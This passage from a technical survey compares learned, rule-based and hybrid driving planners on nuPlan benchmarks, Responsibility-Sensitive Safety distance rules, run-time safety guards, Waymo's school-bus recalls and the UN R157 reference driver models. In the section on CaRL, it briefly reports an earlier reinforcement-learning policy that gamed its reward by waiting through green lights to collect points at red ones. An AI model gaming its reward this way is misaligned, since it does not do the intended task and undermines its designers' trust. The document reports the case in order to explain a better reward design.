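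It is less clear whether the learned traffic tests planners fairly. Every planner in the table scores within 4 points of its result in replayed traffic, which does not react. That is understandable, since most of the road users in nuPlan-R are replayed and the others come from a model that learned to continue such recordings. Such traffic leaves room for whatever the human driver did, which helps the replayed driver and probably also networks trained to copy human drivers. A planner that makes a sensible but different choice benefits less. The experiment therefore gives good evidence against IDM traffic but weaker evidence for replacing it with learned traffic.

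The results also depend on the choice of scenarios. Test14-Hard consists of the scenarios on which PDM-Closed did worst, so it was bound to score poorly there. On randomly chosen scenarios with learned traffic, PDM-Closed still leads with 90.6, followed by Diffusion Planner with 88.5 and PlanTF with 85.0.

Even on the hard set, PDM-Closed fails outright slightly less often than PlanTF, avoiding a score of zero in 80.9% of scenarios against 79.4%. The difference lies in how well the planners drive otherwise. PlanTF scores above one half on every core measure in 67% of scenarios, compared with only 47% for PDM-Closed.

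*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* separates the effects of traffic and scenario more cleanly. It tests the rule-based planner and a policy trained through self-play in eight kinds of traffic, including IDM cars, replayed humans, the imitation model SMART, and learned drivers with cautious or aggressive settings. On 1,000 random scenes from Waymo's recordings, the rule-based planner beats the self-play policy in all eight. On 1,000 scenes chosen for dense interaction, the self-play policy wins in all eight, usually by a wide margin. The ranking therefore depended on the choice of scenes rather than the traffic, at least for these two planners.

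### A learned policy comes close

Imitation was not the only way to train a planner for nuPlan. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, used reinforcement learning, with a simpler reward than earlier driving policies:

reward = (share of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − (final penalty)

The penalty factors are 1 during good driving and lower if, for example, the car is speeding. A collision ends the drive, so the car gets no further reward, and it also receives a final penalty of 1.

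Earlier reward functions added up separate terms for speed, position and direction, which created loopholes. One policy earned points for standing still at red lights, and in some training runs it learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. CaRL's car has only one route to complete, so it gains nothing by waiting.

After training on 500 million time steps of simulated driving on nuPlan, CaRL scored 90.6 on Val14 with reactive traffic, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed. With replayed traffic it scored 91.3 against 92.8. Its collision score was also slightly worse in reactive traffic, at 97.1 against 97.9. CaRL takes 14 milliseconds per decision, while PDM-Closed takes 104. By 2025, a network with 2 million parameters and no driving rules at run time had therefore nearly matched PDM-Closed on this benchmark. CaRL was trained in the same simulator used for the test. PDM-Closed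 also uses simulation, but at run time, to evaluate its proposals.

Reinforcement learning does not reliably produce such a policy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained a policy through self-play on nuPlan's maps, rewarding it for reaching its goal without colliding or leaving the road. The policy scored only 67 on Val14. It made good progress but drove uncomfortably and left too small a time gap to other vehicles.

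In that paper, the policy trained by self-play overfitted to its training partners. Its at-fault collision rate on the interactive scenes was close to zero throughout training when it drove among copies of itself. The rate was about ten times higher among IDM cars and did not steadily improve even after 100 billion steps of driving. Adding reward terms for comfort and staying in lane widened the gap.

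The finding shows that distance driven is a poor measure of the range of situations a policy has trained on, because a billion kilometres among identical drivers may contain few of the situations that other drivers would create. It does not refute Gigaflow, which varied its drivers' rewards and scored 93.8 on Val14 in reactive traffic.

### Three ways of joining planners

PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. On interPlan, which adds obstacles such as crashed cars and building sites to nuPlan scenes, it scores only about 42. It seldom causes a collision, but it covers on average just 45% of the expected route, so its limited expressiveness mainly makes it get stuck. Several teams have tried to fix this by adding a learned planner that can find a way around the obstacles.

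Mosaic, by Le Large and colleagues, runs PDM-Closed alongside FlowDrive*, a learned planner with some rule-based post-processing. Ten times a second, it applies the same check to both planners' paths and rejects any path predicted to cause a collision within 2 seconds. It then follows the path with the higher score. If both paths fail, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

Mosaic scored 94.2 on Val14 in reactive traffic and 54 on interPlan, where FlowDrive* alone scored 44. On the interPlan scenes with crashed cars, each planner alone scored 0 and the combination scored 30, although there are only ten such scenes. Le Large and colleagues also separated the effect of the check from the effect of having two planners:

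| Version | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, as published | 92.2 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive*, as published | 93.0 | 25 | 32 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check and brake | 92.4 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive* with the shared check and brake | 93.4 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.8 | 40 | 38 |
| Both planners with the shared check and brake | 94.2 | 16 | 17 |

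Combining the planners improved the driving but did not reduce collisions. The shared check and the harder brake reduced collisions, and they worked as well with one planner as with two.

*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) switches between planners by scenario. The rule-based PDM-Closed handles routine driving, and a diffusion planner is used when needed. If only one planner scores poorly, the other drives. If both score reasonably well, a running record of their past scores determines which one drives. Control returns to PDM-Closed after it has scored well several times in a row.

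SAH-Drive raised the interPlan score from 42 to 64 and the Test14-Hard score in reactive traffic from 75 to 83. It scored 78 when overtaking parked vehicles, against 9 for PDM-Closed. On the ordinary scenarios of Val14, the score fell from 92 to 90. The learned planner was in control 7% of the time in one routine scene and 43% in one overtaking scene, which fits the idea that it mainly handles hard cases. However, the learned planner alone scored 62 on interPlan, so nearly all the gain there came from that planner rather than from the switching.

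The third design, PDM+PPO, comes from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* and combines PDM-Closed with a self-play policy trained using PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. PDM-Closed drives until all 15 of its proposals score zero, meaning each would crash, leave the road or make no progress. The planner then simulates each of the policy's most probable actions for 1 second and scores the results.

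On Val14 and interPlan the gains were small, from 92.1 to 92.5 and from 41.7 to 43.2. On the densely interactive scenes with IDM traffic, the score doubled from 24 to 48, though the self-play policy alone reached 47. The clearest benefit was that one planner did well on both the random and the interactive scenes. It scored highest in all eight kinds of traffic on the random scenes and in seven of eight on the interactive ones.

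### What governs safety at the handover

These designs use the learned planner when the rules work poorly, which is also when a network trained on recordings of human driving is least likely to be prepared. The IDM's collision proof does not apply then, because the learned planner is choosing the path. Safety depends on what checks that path and on what happens if no path is acceptable.

| Design | When the learned planner can drive | Check on its path | If its path is bad too |
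|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | At any step, if its path scores at least as well | No at-fault collision expected within 2 s | Brakes at 8 m/s² |
| SAH-Drive | When the rules score poorly, or its own record is better | Same kind of score as PDM-Closed | Learned planner keeps driving |
| PDM+PPO | When all 15 proposals score zero | Simulates each action for 1 s | No separate brake |

SAH-Drive, by Fan and colleagues, makes the boldest choice when both planners score poorly. It selects the learned one so that it can look for opportunities. This makes sense for a car stuck behind an obstacle but much less sense if a pedestrian has just stepped into the road, and a low score does not distinguish the two cases. On scenes with jaywalking pedestrians, SAH-Drive scored 47, about the same as PDM-Closed, while Mosaic scored 86.

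SAH-Drive also blends the best learned path with the best rule-based one, weighting the better-scoring path much more heavily. Blending is meant to make aggressive paths milder, but the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. If one path stops behind a parked van and the other passes it on the left, a path halfway between them may clip the van's corner. The planner can also take up to a second to compute a path in difficult scenes. The simulator pauses meanwhile, but a real car at 10 m/s would travel 10 metres.

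How far ahead a check must look depends on speed and braking. Take a car at speed v approaching a stationary obstacle, with a check that looks T seconds ahead and a brake of strength b. The check first objects at a distance of vT, and the car needs v²/(2b) to stop. Leaving aside the delay of one time step, it stops in time if

v < 2bT

Mosaic's check covers the next 2 seconds and assumes braking at 8 m/s², which is enough at speeds up to 32 m/s (115 km/h). With the same braking, a 1-second check is enough up to 16 m/s, and with gentle braking of 4 m/s², only up to 8 m/s (29 km/h). PDM+PPO's check is therefore adequate at city speeds only if the policy's candidate actions include hard braking.

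All of this assumes the forecast is right, and the designs share PDM-Closed's assumption that other road users will keep their present speed and direction. A car waiting to turn has a speed of zero, so the forecast treats it as stationary until it starts to move. Le Large and colleagues inspected Mosaic's 16 remaining collisions. They attribute four to this forecast and to noise in the recorded positions, twelve to faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that begin with a crash already unavoidable, and none to choosing between the planners.

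A second planner also adds less of a safety margin than it would if the two planners failed independently. In Mosaic, the check rejected PDM-Closed's path in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive*'s in 0.37%. Independent failures would coincide in about 0.002% of steps, but the check rejected both paths in 0.12%, about 70 times as often, presumably because situations that are hard for one planner tend to be hard for the other. In those steps, the car depends on a simple forecast and its brakes. The second planner still had an acceptable path in most of the steps in which the first did not, which spares passengers many emergency stops.

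### Better rules, and the best current results

Ghosh and colleagues asked whether PDM-Closed needed a learned partner at all. Their planner RAD keeps its structure and adds abilities:

- It searches for a route at every step. PDM-Closed fixes its paths at the start and never updates them, even if an obstacle blocks them.
- It considers neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic.
- It gives credit for getting closer to the destination.
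- It adds typical manoeuvres, such as swerves, extracted from recorded human driving.
- When the car is blocked, it reduces the penalties for leaving the normal driving area or direction.

RAD scored 80.5 on Test14-Hard in reactive traffic and 72 on interPlan, while PDM-Closed scored 75.2 and 42. Adding LAD, a planner based on a small language model, raised RAD's scores only to 81.4 and 74. Ghosh and colleagues argue that many "hard" scenarios were hard only because PDM-Closed lacked certain manoeuvres, and the interPlan result strongly supports this. A modeller can widen a rule-based planner's range by writing more rules, so low expressiveness is partly due to rules that nobody has written yet. However, RAD takes its extra manoeuvres from data, so it is not purely rule-based.

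Two details of their argument are weaker. They often credit lane changes for the gains, but in their step-by-step test on ordinary nuPlan scenarios, searching for the route at every step added 1.2 points and the neighbouring lanes only 0.1. They also say that RAD closes much of the gap to human driving on Test14-Hard, using a human score of 85.96. That score comes from replayed traffic, but RAD drove in reactive traffic, where the replayed human scores 68.80. RAD had already beaten that score. Neither figure shows how well a person would drive if they could respond to the traffic.

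The main results, with reactive IDM traffic throughout, are these:

| Planner | Val14 | Test14-Hard | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 94.2 | | 54 |
| Gigaflow | 93.8 | | |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | 92.9 | 82.0 | |
| PDM+PPO | 92.5 | | 43 |
| RAD with LAD | 92.4 | 81.4 | 74 |
| RAD | 92.3 | 80.5 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 75.2 | 42 |
| CaRL | 90.6 | | |
| SAH-Drive | 90 | 83 | 64 |

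No planner leads on every test set. Mosaic is ahead on the ordinary scenarios of Val14, SAH-Drive on the hard set, and RAD with LAD on interPlan. Mosaic's lead on Val14 means little, since 0.4 points correspond to about four of the 1,118 scenarios, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* argues that lane following with collision checks nearly solves that test. The paper's own interactive scenes leave much more room for improvement, as PDM+PPO, the best planner there overall, scored between 42 and 64 out of 100, depending on the traffic around it.

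## A learned planner checked by written safety rules

The checks in PDM-Closed and Mosaic assume that a car ahead will hold its present speed. A stricter check would allow for that car braking hard at any moment. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed rules that do this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules limit what a car may do without specifying how its planner works, so in principle they can give a black-box planner the kind of guarantee that otherwise comes from a written formula.

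### Accepting, altering or replacing an action

A run-time check operates between the planner and the car's controls. The planner, often a neural network, proposes an action several times a second. The check compares each proposal with written conditions and accepts it, alters it (for instance, by cutting the throttle) or replaces it with another manoeuvre, usually braking.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains how RSS fits a design that replaces the planner's actions. An RSS rule consists of a condition, such as a minimum distance, and a "proper response", such as braking. The rule needs a proof that a car will not collide if it starts the response while the condition holds, but the planner itself needs no proof. The planner drives as long as the condition holds. A monitor switches to the response when the condition fails and switches back to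 the planner once the condition holds again with some margin.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because they considered it hopeless to demonstrate safety by road testing. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of driving and set a target of one per billion hours. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Even then the result would be weak, since a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without one. The argument is convincing for fatal accidents but much less so for minor crashes, which happen often enough to measure in road tests.

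### The safe distance

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the required distance between them is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2bᵣ) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response and then brakes at bᵣ or harder. The front car brakes at b_f at most.

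Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response takes 1 second, a is 2 m/s², bᵣ is 4 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s².

- During the response, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s.
- It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop.
- The front car needs 20²/16 = 25 m to stop.
- The required distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

That is a time gap of 2.8 seconds. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with its default parameters settles at about 24.6 m, so an RSS check with these values would classify its ordinary following as dangerous and make it brake. Yet 24.6 m is enough if the rear car holds its speed during the response and can also brake at 8 m/s², since it then needs only 20 m.

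The proof for the rear car depends on these assumptions:

- The front car never brakes harder than b_f and never reverses.
- The rear car responds within ρ, which has to cover sensing, computing and the delay in the brakes.
- It accelerates by no more than a while responding.
- It can then brake at bᵣ, whatever the road surface, until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the distance is still unsafe, it stays put.
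- It knows the distance and both speeds.
- It starts from a safe distance.

The formula also assumes that bᵣ is smaller than b_f, so once the front car is slower than the rear car, it stays slower until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at both points. Every dangerous episode begins at a safe distance and ends at a safe distance or a standstill, so the argument holds for any number of episodes in a row.

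*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to verify that no collisions occur along the road, then compiled the verified model into Python while preserving the proof. The mathematics is therefore sound, and any doubts are about the assumptions.

### What milder assumptions cost

A developer can shorten the distance by assuming less dangerous conditions. The table changes the example's values and keeps both cars at 20 m/s.

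| Assumption | Required distance (m) | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 | No braking by the front car |
| Original values | 56.5 | Front car hits something and stops faster than its brakes allow |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 48.2 | An emergency stop on a dry road |
| Rear car does not accelerate during the response | 45.0 | The planner is speeding up when the danger begins |
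| Response takes 0.5 s | 40.4 | Late detection |
| Rear car always manages 6 m/s² | 36.3 | A wet or icy road |
| Response takes 0.5 s and rear car manages 6 m/s² | 22.0 | Late detection or a slippery road |

The minimum gap in the last row is shorter than the IDM's. The proof holds in every row, but it covers fewer real situations as the assumptions become milder. If a car keeps a gap of 48.2 m and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² after all, the rear car can hit it at about 8 m/s, or 30 km/h.

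Larger safety gaps also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If cars are 5 m long and travel at 20 m/s, each lane can carry about 1,170 cars an hour with gaps of 56.5 m and about 2,430 with gaps of 24.6 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that extreme parameter values would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to choose reasonable ones.

These values also determine how much of the learned planner's expressiveness remains. With the original values, the written response would, much of the time, override a network that has learned to follow at 25 m, as many people do.

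### Not causing a collision

RSS considers two cars to be in danger only if they are too close both along the road and across it. The required response depends on which of these distances became unsafe last. If a car swerves towards another beside it, the swerving driver must stop moving sideways. The other driver must still brake or steer away if this can prevent the crash without causing another.

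Sometimes a car can't avoid a crash. In the earlier example of a car at 5 m/s appearing 10 m ahead of one at 20 m/s, the rear car crashes however well it brakes. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is responsible. RSS therefore guarantees only that a car will not cause a collision, and the car can still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if everybody followed the rules, but human drivers do not follow them.

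The guarantee is even weaker when something blocks the view. A car that allowed for a hidden vehicle at any possible speed could never pull out of a side road next to a building, so RSS lets it assume that hidden vehicles travel at reasonable speeds and that hidden pedestrians will not suddenly step out. RSS also lets a car assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance. If the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car, the car behind may hit it without having broken any rule.

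The rules need new values for pedestrians in view. If a person standing in a residential street has a response time of half a second and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², they could move 50 cm before stopping again, so the car must be able to stop outside that radius. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a radius of about 15 m, but its formula gives about 5 m with the same values.

The proof also assumes that the car detects its surroundings correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. How much this helps depends on how independent the subsystems are. Mosaic's two planners tended to fail together, and fog or an unusual object might likewise cause errors in both sensing subsystems.

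### Tests on learned planners

In simulation, written checks usually prevent many of a learned planner's collisions. *SafetyNet* (2021) compared a learned planner's driving with and without a rule-based fallback. The fallback cut collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, while passive behaviour rose by 29.5%. The learned planner's typical mistakes included cutting corners too closely and treating large vehicles as car-sized, which a geometric check can easily catch.

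*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports less dramatic results. Its guard alters the final commands of TFv6, an already trained network that drives from camera, lidar and radar data. Four rules limit throttle and braking in response to obstacles, speed limits, red lights and pedestrians, and a fifth limits steering at high speed. If a command breaks a rule, the guard substitutes the nearest permitted command.

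Suppose that the car is doing 15 m/s, 20 m before a red light, and the network asks for half throttle. If the guard counts on braking at 4 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop is

√(2 × 4 × 20) ≈ 12.6 m/s

The car is 2.4 m/s too fast. The guard divides this excess by a set speed, say 5 m/s, and replaces half throttle with about half braking, leaving the steering unchanged. The calculation is easy to follow, but it does not prove that the car will stop at the line, which would now require braking at 5.6 m/s².

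The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance similar to that of RSS but leaves out acceleration during the response, as in the 45 m row of the table. It applies only to obstacles near the network's planned path, because checking everything ahead would make the vehicle brake for parked cars on bends. The guard gets most of its information about the scene from the network it is supposed to correct. A separate radar channel can detect solid objects that the network does not recognise, but both could miss a red light.

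On Fail2Drive, a simulated test with unusual situations, the guard raised the success rate by 15% and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. The overall driving score, which combines progress with penalties for collisions and other faults, did not change, so something else probably got worse, perhaps the distance covered.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives its checker a separate detection system, so the planner and the checker are less likely to miss the same object. The checker scores the planner's paths much as PDM-Closed does. If it rejects them all, a general-purpose vision-language model chooses a type of manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing an obstacle, and a written program turns that choice into a path, which the checker must also approve. On Fail2Drive, the system nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals, though in some cases the car avoided a collision by stopping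 and then found no acceptable way to continue.

A check can also help a car get further. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a layer that refines the paths of a learned planner called VAD. On 220 routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 and average route completion rose by 15.83 percentage points. Because the cars drove further, collisions per kilometre fell more steeply than the total, from 8.19 to 5.62. That is still a collision about every 180 metres, so the improvement partly reflects how poor the original planner was.

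The same paper measures the effects of the planner's components separately on 36 routes. Without the test for overlap between vehicles, collisions rose from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance. Without the term that rewards progress, there were only 2 collisions, but the cars moved forward much less.

Two other tests suggest that the success of such checks depends heavily on the car's surroundings. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a filter that changes an action if it would take the car too close to the edge of the road. The researchers deliberately used a poorly trained network, which averaged between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions per 30-second run without the filter, depending on the scenario. The filter eliminated them all. But the test lasted only ten minutes in total, and the filter only had to avoid a fixed road edge, not vehicles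 that could brake or change lanes.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does not prevent every crash with other cars. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) added an RSS safeguard to a car that followed the Gipps car-following rule and simulated about 7,200 km of unusually dangerous traffic. The car averaged 56.2 km/h and had 61 collisions. With a safeguard that learned when to intervene, it averaged 59.3 km/h, had 54 collisions and braked hard 37% less often. The difference of seven collisions could be due to chance, but the RSS version's lower speed evidently did not make it safer.

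### Stated designs and measured effects

Companies publish much more about how they combine learning and rules than about what the rules achieve. In Mobileye's 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a planner that chooses among options such as following the car ahead or overtaking it on the left. Machine learning can estimate the long-term value of each option, while RSS limits the resulting commands. They expect these limits to matter only in extreme cases, since a good planner should rarely come near them.

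Waymo and PlusAI also check a learned planner's paths separately, while Tesla relies on an end-to-end network. An end-to-end network can still have a written check on its final commands, as TFv6 does in the experiment by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its robotaxis are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This figure covers the whole system, including the sensors, the learned driver, the checks and the choice of where to operate, so it cannot show how many crashes the checks prevented. Testing that directly would mean driving on public roads without the checks, which no responsible company would do. However, a company could publish how often its checks overrule the planner and what simulations predict would have happened if they hadn't.

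### The school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Starting in September 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The software already had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and therefore move off.

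Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritises keeping out of the way over remaining stationary. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault. It formally recalled the software in December.

The published cause shows that a system can contain the right behaviour and still fail to follow it. The cars stopped or slowed for the buses, but another goal then took priority over stopping. A rule that no other goal could override would have prevented this failure, provided the car recognised the bus and its signals. The failure also supports Mobileye's argument about testing, because a change to the prediction method exposed a conflict with existing features.

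The filing does not state whether the prediction method or the features for priority vehicles were learned or written. It also does not mention the separate layer of checks, so readers cannot tell from it whether that layer had a rule for school buses. The case is therefore poor evidence either that neural networks ignore traffic rules or that written checks do not work.

An RSS distance check would probably not have helped. A car can pass a stationary bus at a safe distance from the bus itself, but the danger is that children may step out from behind it. RSS ordinarily lets a driver assume that hidden pedestrians will not step out, while the law on school buses exists because children sometimes do. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) makes the related point that RSS and similar methods work with distances and speeds and are not designed to detect that a planner has misunderstood a scene.

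The problem continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes a later case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

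In this case, a strict rule to wait for every school bus with active signals would have made no difference if the software treated the assistant's answer as correct. A rule to stay stopped whenever the car's sensor data conflicted with the assistant's answer might have worked, but it would also leave more cars stuck in traffic. The NTSB account is preliminary and does not give a probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The 19 Austin violations the article mentions don't measure how the cars behaved after the update, because an email from NHTSA to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), had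 already given that number on 24 November 2025, a week after the update was complete. By then the Austin school district had asked Waymo not to drive while children were travelling to and from school.

St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo responded to the new inquiry by saying it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

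Other Waymo recalls in 2026 also involved hazards or instructions that a distance rule does not cover. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In another recall, NHTSA warned that the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on an update, but Rivers reports eleven more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None of them caused a collision or injury.

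On 30 November, Rivers reported two further recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned the closed lanes, and Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. This written rule works even if nobody knows which part of the software was at fault, but it prevents every freeway trip to avoid a small number of errors. The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

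## The reference drivers in United Nations regulations

United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping on motorways, uses driver models to decide which crashes an automated vehicle should have avoided. One of its annexes describes two rule-based models of a "competent and careful" human driver. A tester runs the automated system and one of these reference drivers through the same simulated scene. A crash counts as preventable if the reference driver avoids it, in which case the automated vehicle should avoid it too; otherwise it counts as unpreventable.

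The two models cover cut-ins, sudden braking by the car ahead, and cut-outs, in which the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle. Under the regulation, the models are guidance for distinguishing preventable crashes from unpreventable ones.

A reference driver must be able to crash, because otherwise every crash would count as preventable. Being provably collision-free would therefore be a drawback for the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) here, as it was when Punzo and colleagues tested human-factor additions to it.

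### The Competent and Careful Driver Model

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, set out the parameters of the older approach, the Competent and Careful Driver Model (CCDM). In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 m to either side of the centre of its lane without any response from the reference driver.
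2. Once the other car leaves that zone, the reference driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking.
3. After these 1.15 s, the reference driver brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 s. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed.
4. Braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 s and stays there. The reference driver never steers.

Suppose that a slower car cuts in and holds its speed, and that the reference driver is closing on it at 8 m/s. To avoid a crash, the reference driver has to lose all 8 m/s before the gap runs out:

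| Phase | Duration (s) | Gap used up (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and delay | 1.15 | 9.2 |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 | 4.3 |
| Full braking | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| Total | 2.50 | 15.7 |

If the gap is 16 m when the other car leaves its wandering zone, the reference driver slows down in time to avoid it by 30 cm. If the gap is 15 m, the reference driver hits the other car at about 3.3 m/s (12 km/h), provided that the other car has moved far enough across to be in the way. If an automated vehicle crashed in the same situation, the crash would therefore count as preventable from 16 m but not from 15 m.

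The delay before braking accounts for more than half of the 15.7 m. A driver who braked just as hard but half a second sooner would need only 11.7 m. The choice of reaction time therefore shifts the boundary of the standard by several metres.

### How the scenario changes the verdict

The verdict also depends on how the simulated scene describes the other car. The example assumes that it keeps a constant speed, as a simplified scenario might. Small departures from this assumption change the gap that the CCDM needs:

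| What the other car does after leaving its zone | Gap needed (m) | Verdict on a crash from 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates at 1 m/s² | 12.9 | Preventable |
| Holds its speed | 15.7 | Unpreventable |
| Brakes at 1 m/s² | 19.3 | Unpreventable |

The path a car takes across the road can also determine whether the reference driver avoids a crash. A simplified cut-in might run smoothly from the centre of one lane to the centre of the next, whereas a real driver may drift 40 cm towards the line, stay there for a few seconds and then swing across. The drift starts the CCDM's reaction time early, so the reference driver is ready to brake as soon as the time to collision falls below 2 s. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, that happens at a gap of 16 m. Braking takes only 6.5 m, so the reference driver easily avoids the crash. Replacing the drift with a smooth path could make the crash unpreventable,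 even at the same speeds.

The CCDM's fixed reaction time is a weakness in fast cut-ins, because the danger develops further before the model starts to brake. For example, a car 1.8 m wide might cut in from a lane 3.5 m wide. If it moves sideways at 0.4 m/s, it is just reaching the lane marking when the CCDM starts to brake. At 1 m/s, it is already about 70 cm over the marking.

### The Fuzzy Safety Model

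Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, led by Konstantinos Mattas, developed the regulation's other reference driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM). The FSM predicts both cars' paths instead of waiting for the other car to leave a fixed zone. It checks whether the paths could conflict, first across the road and then along it. If they could, it calculates two measures of risk, each between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic allows these intermediate values, whereas ordinary logic would classify a situation only as safe or unsafe.

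The proactive measure rises when a car is no longer driving defensively. While the other measure is zero, braking is proportional to it:

braking = proactive measure × 4 m/s²

A value of 0.25 therefore produces gentle braking at 1 m/s². The critical measure rises above zero when a crash is imminent, and braking can then reach 6 m/s². This is weaker than the CCDM's 7.6 m/s², so the FSM depends on braking early.

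In a 2022 paper, Mattas and colleagues argued that this logic lets a driver respond in proportion to the threat, for example by slowing down calmly. They applied the regulation's models to ordinary motorway driving from highD and, according to Olleja and colleagues, found that the FSM often braked for cars in the next lane that never crossed the lane marking. This would be a nuisance in a planner, but Mattas and colleagues intended the models for judging critical situations, not for controlling a car in uneventful traffic.

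Needless braking by the FSM can still make a crash count as preventable when no human could have prevented it at the last moment. Suppose that a car drifts slightly within its lane and swings across two seconds later. A human driver might reasonably ignore the drift and then face a closing speed of 8 m/s at a gap of 15 m. If the FSM brakes at 1 m/s² for those two seconds in response to the drift, it faces a closing speed of 6 m/s at a gap of 17 m. With the CCDM's reaction time and brakes, a driver would crash in the first case and have 6 m to spare in the second.

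### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on dangerous cut-ins from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their own routes in six parts of the United States. The study yielded 685 suitable events, only three of them crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of these events and kept 51, of which Olleja and colleagues could reconstruct and use 38. All 38 were near-crashes in which an undistracted driver braked, and no driver had avoided the danger by steering.

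For each event, the team reconstructed the other car's path from video. They removed the human driver's response, let that driver's car continue at constant speed, and handed control to a reference driver as soon as its model triggered braking. The other car always repeated its recorded movement. When neither the human nor a reference driver responded, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | CCDM | FSM |
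|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The CCDM did not brake in four events, none of which ended in a crash. In three of them, the other car sped up and the time to collision stayed above 2 s, so these three do not count against the model. Its three crashes all involved a car that moved sideways quickly, as expected from the model's fixed reaction time.

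The position of the other car shows the same delay. When the human drivers began to slow down, the other car was typically 23 cm short of the lane marking. When the CCDM began to brake, the other car was typically 24 cm over the marking. For the FSM, the other car's median position was 30 cm short of the marking, close to the human figure. In five events, though, the FSM braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it responded to a car two lanes away.

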